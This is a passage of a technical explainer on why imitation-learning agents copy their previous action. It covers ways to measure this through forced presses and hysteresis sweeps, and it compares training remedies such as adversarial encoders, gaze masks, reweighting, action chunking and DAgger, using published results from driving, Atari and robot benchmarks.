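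A burst of new presses after the first release would point to self-delusion, while a single long press would point to a low release rate. In the two-state model, the chance of a new press falls back to 0.1 percent as soon as the key comes up. If the agent instead treats its own press as evidence about whom it is imitating, as in the earlier example with 1 percent habitual pressers, its chance of pressing again is still about 43 percent after one step with the key up.

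A tester can measure hysteresis by **sweeping the evidence up and down**. The tester starts with the key up, gradually moves a closed door closer or fades it into view, and notes when pressing becomes the more likely action. Then, with the key down, the tester moves the door away and notes when releasing becomes more likely. The gap between the two points is the hysteresis band, which was 2.0 wide for the model key.

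A slow reaction can look like such a band. If the evidence rises and then falls by 0.1 per step and the agent reacts five steps late, it starts pressing 0.5 above its threshold and stops 0.5 below it, which creates a false band 1.0 wide. Sweeping at half the speed halves a false band but leaves a real one unchanged. A tester with access to the network can avoid the problem by holding the evidence at each level and reading the probability of a press twice, once with the key recorded as up and once as down.

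Comparing the two sets of probabilities also distinguishes copying from poor perception. If they are the same, the recorded key doesn't affect the policy at that point. If neither changes as the door gets closer, the policy isn't responding to the door, and removing the past actions from its input would not help.

| Step | Published precedent | Result that would rule something out |
|---|---|---|
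| Compare frequency, length and context | Partial: Baker and colleagues compared the share of idle time in Minecraft, but none of the game studies above gives all three for one key | All match: no amplification in the places tested |
| Force a press in the record only | Partial: Lee swapped the last command or set it to zero, without timing the effect | The key comes up at once: the recorded action doesn't sustain the press |
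| Force a press in the game only | None among the studies above | The key comes up at once: changes in the image don't sustain the press |
| Sweep the evidence both ways | End points only: the toy score of Yue and colleagues uses two of the four combinations of obstacle and light | The two points coincide at every speed: no hysteresis for this key |

Players may have a band too, so finding one in the agent does not prove that it has a bad habit. How close the door was when each recorded press began and ended gives an estimate of the players' band. If the agent's band is no wider, the agent has copied a feature of how people press the key. If it is much wider, and the forced presses also persist, the agent is relying on its previous action more than the players did.

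## Training changes meant to break the habit

Engineers can change how they train an agent that relies on its previous action more than the players did. Copying the previous action lowers the training loss when the input contains a trace of that action and the policy makes a separate choice at every step. It does the most harm when the recordings contain no examples of getting out of a repeated action. Researchers have tried to change each of these three conditions.

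In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues compared several remedies in the CARLA driving simulator. They used 100 hours of recordings published by Codevilla and colleagues but withheld the car's speed reading, so a policy needed several frames to judge how fast anything was moving. At each traffic level, each policy drove 25 routes in each of four kinds of weather, for a total of 100 episodes. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of successes in the training town, over three trained policies per method.

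| Training | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 37.6 ± 6.1 | 13.1 ± 1.8 |
| Seven frames, no remedy | 67.1 ± 10.8 | 34.1 ± 7.5 |
| Past frames dropped at random | 70.1 ± 4.0 | 35.6 ± 3.5 |
| Adversary against the previous action | 58.0 ± 8.0 | 31.2 ± 5.2 |
| More weight on changes of action | 74.4 ± 7.3 | 41.9 ± 6.2 |
| Memory trained on changes of action | 78.1 ± 0.9 | 52.0 ± 2.3 |
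| DAgger, 150,000 queries | 69.7 ± 8.4 | 42.7 ± 5.7 |

With only three policies per method, a difference of a few episodes could be due to chance. Success counts also don't measure the habit directly, but Chuang and colleagues report that the policy without a remedy often failed by stopping for an obstacle and never moving again.

### Hiding the previous action

A policy that sees only the current frame has no history to copy, but in dense traffic such a policy succeeded less than half as often as the policy with seven frames. In HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, cloning earned an average reward of 4 from single images and 615 from pairs of images. Removing the history therefore makes sense only when one frame shows everything the task requires. Even then, another input may reveal the last action, as when Lee's drone copied its measured velocity after its last command was removed from its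 inputs.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale took a milder approach in ChauffeurNet, a driving network they described in 2018. During training, they randomly hid the inputs most likely to mislead the network. This is easy to add, but it made almost no difference in the CARLA comparison. A version of it did worse than plain cloning with history in five of the six simulated robot tasks in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Wen, Lin and colleagues point out that ChauffeurNet's misleading cue was a single number in the input, whereas in their tasks the network has to combine many past observations to work out the cue.

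Random hiding can also fail because a large network can learn separate rules for inputs with and without a history. The history is always present when the policy acts, so the policy uses the rule for inputs with a history, which can still be to copy.

Wen, Lin and colleagues tried to remove only the misleading part of the history. An encoder network E turns the recent observations into a short list of numbers e, from which a second network F predicts the next action. A third network D, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action from e. The training adjusts E and F to minimise

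error of F − α · (error of D) + λ · (information passed from E to F)

while D tries to minimise its own error. E therefore does better when e predicts the next action well but the previous one badly. D also receives the demonstrator's next action, so E gains nothing by discarding information that the two actions share. The last term penalises all information in e, whether or not it concerns the previous action.

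The average reward rose from 592 to 1,296 in Walker2d, where the demonstrators earned 2,428, and from 293 to 1,086 in Hopper, where they earned 1,780. But the penalty on information alone, without any adversary, raised the rewards to 962 and 473, so part of the gain came from making the network more selective in general.

This treatment can also remove too much repetition. Wen and colleagues repeated their test of how well a policy's earlier actions predict its next one. In Walker2d and Reacher, the treated policy's actions were harder to predict than the demonstrator's, with an error 24 percent higher in Walker2d and about twice as high in Reacher. Some of that may be noise, but a player who has to hold a key for half a second needs some persistence. An engineer should therefore check that the treated agent's press lengths match the players', rather than only trying to reduce repetition.

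The adversary has so far worked only when the input is a short list of numbers, such as joint positions. Wen and colleagues report no significant improvement yet with images, and in CARLA their method scored slightly below plain behavioral cloning. Chuan Wen and Yang Gao co-wrote both the paper that introduced the method and the one that tested it in CARLA, so the comparison probably wasn't biased against it.

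### Masks, gaze and markers

When the cue has a fixed place in the image, like the brake light, a learner can avoid it without losing the rest of the history. OREO, which Park, Seo and others proposed in 2021, hides whole objects at random. A network first learns to describe each image with a fixed set of codes, giving similar-looking parts the same code. Training then picks codes at random and hides every part of the image that has them. It hides whole objects because even a few visible pixels of a brake light would show whether it was on. But OREO doesn't identify which object is misleading, so it hides the pedestrian as readily as the brake light.

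A person's eyes can supply that knowledge. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked during 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. They turned the gaze points into a mask for each frame, bright where the player was looking and dimmer where the player had looked shortly before or would look shortly afterwards. The training loss is

L = cloning loss + λ · (mean squared difference between activity map and gaze mask)

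where the activity map shows which parts of the image the network's last image layer responds to most strongly. The trained agent doesn't need an eye tracker.

In one version of the games, the image also showed the player's previous action, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. The table gives the average improvement over plain cloning across the 15 games.

| Training | Normal games | Previous action shown |
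|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Gaze penalty | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO and gaze penalty | 21.9% | 29.3% |

The gaze penalty helped about twice as much when the cue was in view, which suggests that it reduced reliance on the cue. But it didn't remove the harm, because in 11 of the 15 games the agent with the gaze penalty and the cue in view scored lower than plain cloning on normal images. If an engineer knows where the cue is, covering it is still the better option.

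Eye tracking also takes time and equipment. Banayeeanzade and colleagues still got reasonable results with gaze data for only 20 percent of the recordings in the two games where they tested this. OREO is slow to train, so they left it out of their driving experiments.

They also state that their method doesn't address the copycat problem, by which they mean misleading patterns over time. The printed action in their Atari test is a copycat cue, but it sits in a corner where players rarely look. More often, the last action shows in the movement of something the demonstrator has to watch, such as the road or the robot's hand, so a gaze mask leaves it visible.

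In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) have the demonstrator stick small printed markers on some relevant objects and name others aloud. A program blacks out the rest of each image, and a policy learns from what is left. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or prompts.

In a simulated test, a robot arm learned to pick up a red block from demonstrations that placed it on the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, the arm almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while with the other methods it succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. But the method also trained on additional images of randomly arranged scenes, labelled with the block's position, which may explain part of its success in the middle. For a coffee-making task, users attached the markers in less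 than 15 seconds.

The experiment deals with irrelevant objects, not repeated actions. The policy still receives the arm's recent joint angles, which no marker or mask covers, so it could continue its last movement.

### Giving changes of action more weight

Instead of hiding the cue, an engineer can increase the training penalty for copying. In 2021, Wen and others proposed giving more weight in the loss to frames where the demonstrator's action changes quickly, which is where copying fails. In dense CARLA traffic, this raised successes from 34 to 42. The method needs no new data and only a small change to the training program.

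For rare actions, though, these weights can distort the learned rates. Suppose frames on which the model player presses or releases the key count ten times as much as other frames, and nothing in the image indicates when the player will do so. The learner then fits an onset rate of 1.0 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and a release rate of 71 percent instead of 20 percent. It presses the key about ten times as often as the player and holds it for an average of 1.4 steps instead of five, so weights meant to prevent a habit of holding the key create a habit of tapping it.

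The weights don't cause this distortion if the image fully determines every press and release, because the correct action is then certain on each frame. The ALICE weights of Spencer and colleagues also avoid it, because they depend on the situation, not on the demonstrator's action.

Chuang and colleagues instead build the emphasis on change into the network. A memory network receives all seven frames and learns to predict the change in action, r = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. A separate policy network receives the current frame and the memory network's internal features m, and predicts the action itself. Training the policy can't alter the memory network, so it can't make that network go back to recording the last action.

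The justification is a bound on I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁), the information that m provides about the next action beyond what the previous action already does:

I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(r | aₜ₋₁) − H(r | m)

H stands for uncertainty. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so training m to predict r raises the bound. On most frames r is close to zero whatever the previous action was, so recording that action in m does little to help predict r.

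This method had the most successes in both kinds of traffic. Chuang and colleagues also tested it on frames where the car was moving, the policy chose to keep driving, and the scene gave no reason to stop. They replaced the six past frames with copies of the current one, so the car appeared to be standing still. The correct action was to start driving, but the policy without a remedy chose to stay put in 41 percent of cases. That fell to 23 percent with more weight on changes and to 16 percent with the memory network. Unlike the success counts, this test isolates the policy's reliance on apparent motion, which can keep a stopped car from starting.

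It is less clear whether removing the previous action explains the improvement. Chuang and colleagues also tested a version in which they trained the memory to predict the previous action, which should make it keep the information the method is meant to remove. That version succeeded in 47 episodes of dense traffic, compared with 52 for the full method and 34 for the policy without a remedy. A version with a memory trained to predict the next action succeeded in 41. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the memory separate from the policy.

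That result also suggests that predicting past actions as an extra task can help, although it makes the network retain the information an adversary tries to remove. The extra task suits a policy that loses track of which plan it was following, while the adversary suits one that keeps following a plan too long because it relies too much on its past actions.

### Cleaning the recordings

Removing the unwanted actions from the demonstrations seems more direct, and it worked for Cowling's frozen arm. Idle frames are easy to find because no key is down or no joint is moving, but stray key presses have no such recognisable form.

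Filtering out actions only because they are rare would be a mistake, since it can remove useful actions along with accidents. Suppose 30 of the model player's 36 presses in an hour open doors and six are accidents. The key is down for 0.5 percent of the time, so a filter that removes every action below 1 percent deletes all 36 presses, and the agent never learns to open a door. A lower threshold wouldn't help, because the accidents and the useful presses involve the same key. The filter needs other information, such as whether a door was in view or opened shortly afterwards. It would still make errors, such as deleting a sensible attempt to open a locked door.

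Removing a press by cutting its frames out of the recording joins two moments that were never adjacent, which disrupts the training of a policy that receives a history. It is safer to leave the frames in the input and give them no weight in the loss.

The moment when a player releases a key pressed by accident should keep its weight in training, because it shows how to correct the same error the agent might make later. Giving no weight to only the start of the press removes the bad example and keeps the correction. None of the studies above tests this on key presses.

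### Committing to several actions at once

Carrying out actions in chunks gives the policy fewer chances to copy its last action. Over 1,000 steps, a policy that chooses one action at a time reads its input 1,000 times, while one that carries out chunks of 25 actions reads it 40 times. Copying also becomes less accurate when the policy predicts further ahead. On recordings of the model player, "repeat the last action" is right 99.8 percent of the time one step ahead, compared with 99.5 percent for "never press". From four steps ahead, "never press" is more accurate, and at 25 steps repeating is right only 99.0 percent of the time.

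The policy in the theory section learned both rates correctly but never let go of a key, because it always took the likelier action. Chunks can fix even this. If the policy plans 25 steps at once and takes the likelier state of the key for each, it holds the key for three more steps and releases it on the fourth, because by then the player would probably have let go.

But chunks also commit the agent to its mistakes. If a pedestrian steps out just after the policy receives an image, a policy with 25-step chunks may react 24 steps late, which is almost half a second in OCBench and 2.4 seconds for an agent that acts ten times a second. An agent that plans to hold the wrong key will keep holding it until the chunk ends. Chunks must be long enough to include the change of action. If a chunk is shorter than the demonstrator's pause, the agent may plan only to stand still, after which it gets the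 same image and makes the same plan. That may be why Cowling's Diffusion Policy could freeze even though it plans ahead.

Zhang and colleagues give another reason to use chunks, which applies even when the demonstrator's action depends only on the present state. They consider systems that are stable on their own, meaning that two runs with the same commands converge even if they start slightly apart. Many robot arms behave this way when the policy sends them target positions, because a fast built-in controller moves the arm towards each target. Reacting to every small deviation in such a system can do more harm than letting it settle. With long enough chunks, the closed-loop error is at most a constant times the error on the demonstrations, however long the run lasts.

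The guarantee holds only if the policy carries out the chunk it predicts. It no longer applies if the policy plans 25 actions, performs the first and then plans again. In a simulated tool-hanging task, carrying out slightly longer chunks greatly improved success, while training the policy to predict further ahead had less effect. The guarantee also fails for systems that don't settle by themselves, such as a robot that is losing its balance.

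In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues treat a chunk of actions as a series of delayed policies. The first action is based on the current observation, the second on an observation one step old, and so on until the policy receives a new observation. A policy with a constant delay of k steps should therefore resemble one with chunks of about 2k steps, whose actions are also based on observations about k steps old on average.

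A delayed policy still chooses a new action at every step, but its input doesn't reflect its latest actions. The last action it can infer is several steps old and predicts the current one poorly, for the same reason that copying fails several steps ahead. This may be why the randomly delayed policies did well in OCBench. However, a policy with a fixed delay always reacts late, whereas one with chunks responds immediately whenever it takes a new observation.

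### Corrections from the demonstrator

All the methods above work with situations that the demonstrator reached. DAgger, which is short for dataset aggregation, adds situations that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and repeat from step 2.

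One round of this fills the gap in the model player's recordings. The learner with the slow release spends about 2,400 frames an hour past the thirtieth step of a press, while the player's own hour most likely has none. The player can now label each of these frames "let go".

Ross and colleagues use their bound to prove that, after enough rounds, at least one policy in the series has an extra cost of about uTε, where ε is the error of the best available policy on all the situations collected. This cost grows with the length of the run instead of its square. But the guarantee doesn't necessarily apply to the last policy, and Lee's drone flew best after the first round. The guarantee is also of little use if ε stays large because the inputs lack information the policy needs.

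The results vary widely by task. In Walker2d, Wen, Lin and colleagues raised the reward from 592 to 701 with 100 queries to the demonstrator, and to 2,170 with 1,000 queries, close to the demonstrator's 2,428. In Humanoid, 500,000 queries raised the reward to only 812, compared with the demonstrator's 4,963. In CARLA, DAgger did worse than the memory network despite 150,000 extra answers from the demonstrator.

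The demonstrator in these experiments was a program that could label any number of frames with actions. A person labeling 150,000 frames at ten frames a second would need more than four hours without a break. They would also have to judge what they would do in a run they aren't controlling. This is difficult for a key press, because whether to release the key now depends on when and why they would have pressed it. Collecting the labels also requires letting an unfinished policy act, which is acceptable in a game but not on a public road.

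Zhang and colleagues show that smaller corrections can sometimes be enough. In some of the demonstrations, a program adds random noise to the demonstrator's actions as the robot carries them out, but records the actions the demonstrator intended. The data then include recoveries from small errors, collected without running the learner. The other demonstrations have no added noise, because using only noisy ones would shift the data away from the path the robot should follow. In HalfCheetah this worked about as well as methods that collect data in several rounds, and in Humanoid it could work better, partly because a poor learner's own runs weren't very useful there.

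This proof applies to smooth continuous control, not to key presses. An equivalent for keys might be for the game to hold a key down at random for a second or two while recording whether the player's finger is on it. That would provide examples of long, unwanted presses along with the correct response, though it would irritate the player somewhat.

### Whether scale makes the remedies unnecessary

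A larger network with more data might solve the problem without these training changes. Yue and colleagues found that larger P2P models, trained on more play, depended more on the image. But Park and Levine gave their policies unlimited new demonstrations, and those that chose each action from the current state still failed almost completely.

Yue and colleagues measured how policies responded to swapped frames in recordings, while Park and Levine counted successes in closed loop. A larger policy can depend on the image more than a smaller one does and still depend on it too little, or react to it in the wrong way.

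The policies also had different information. P2P receives ten seconds of history, including its own actions, which can show which plan it has begun. Park and Levine's step-by-step policies received only the current state, and no amount of data can make up for the missing history. Their policies with a history are a closer comparison to P2P, but it is still unclear whether copying made those policies do worse.

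The kind of data added also differed. P2P's recordings come from many people playing many games, so additional hours are likely to include new mistakes and recoveries, while OCBench's script produces new variations of the same narrow movements. Park and Levine found that training on 50,000 demonstrations of the block task gave slightly lower success than training on 10,000 from the same script, and making the networks four times larger didn't reverse this. They suggest that a network that memorises a smaller set may stay closer to a path the script followed, but they haven't tested this explanation.

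The type of action may also matter. P2P mostly chooses among keys, while OCBench's arm moves continuously, with 50 actions a second. Zhang and colleagues cite a proof by Simchowitz and others that, for some unstable continuous systems, no method that learns only from the demonstrator's own runs can prevent errors from growing exponentially. Noise or corrections in the data could prevent this growth, but a larger network would not.

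A larger network can also help alongside these remedies. In OCBench, policies that predicted actions in chunks, and so could commit to a plan, kept improving up to about half a billion parameters. To find out whether scale also reduces copying, researchers would have to train OCBench policies with a history at several sizes, then measure how often they succeed, how much they repeat themselves, and how much their actions change when only the history changes.
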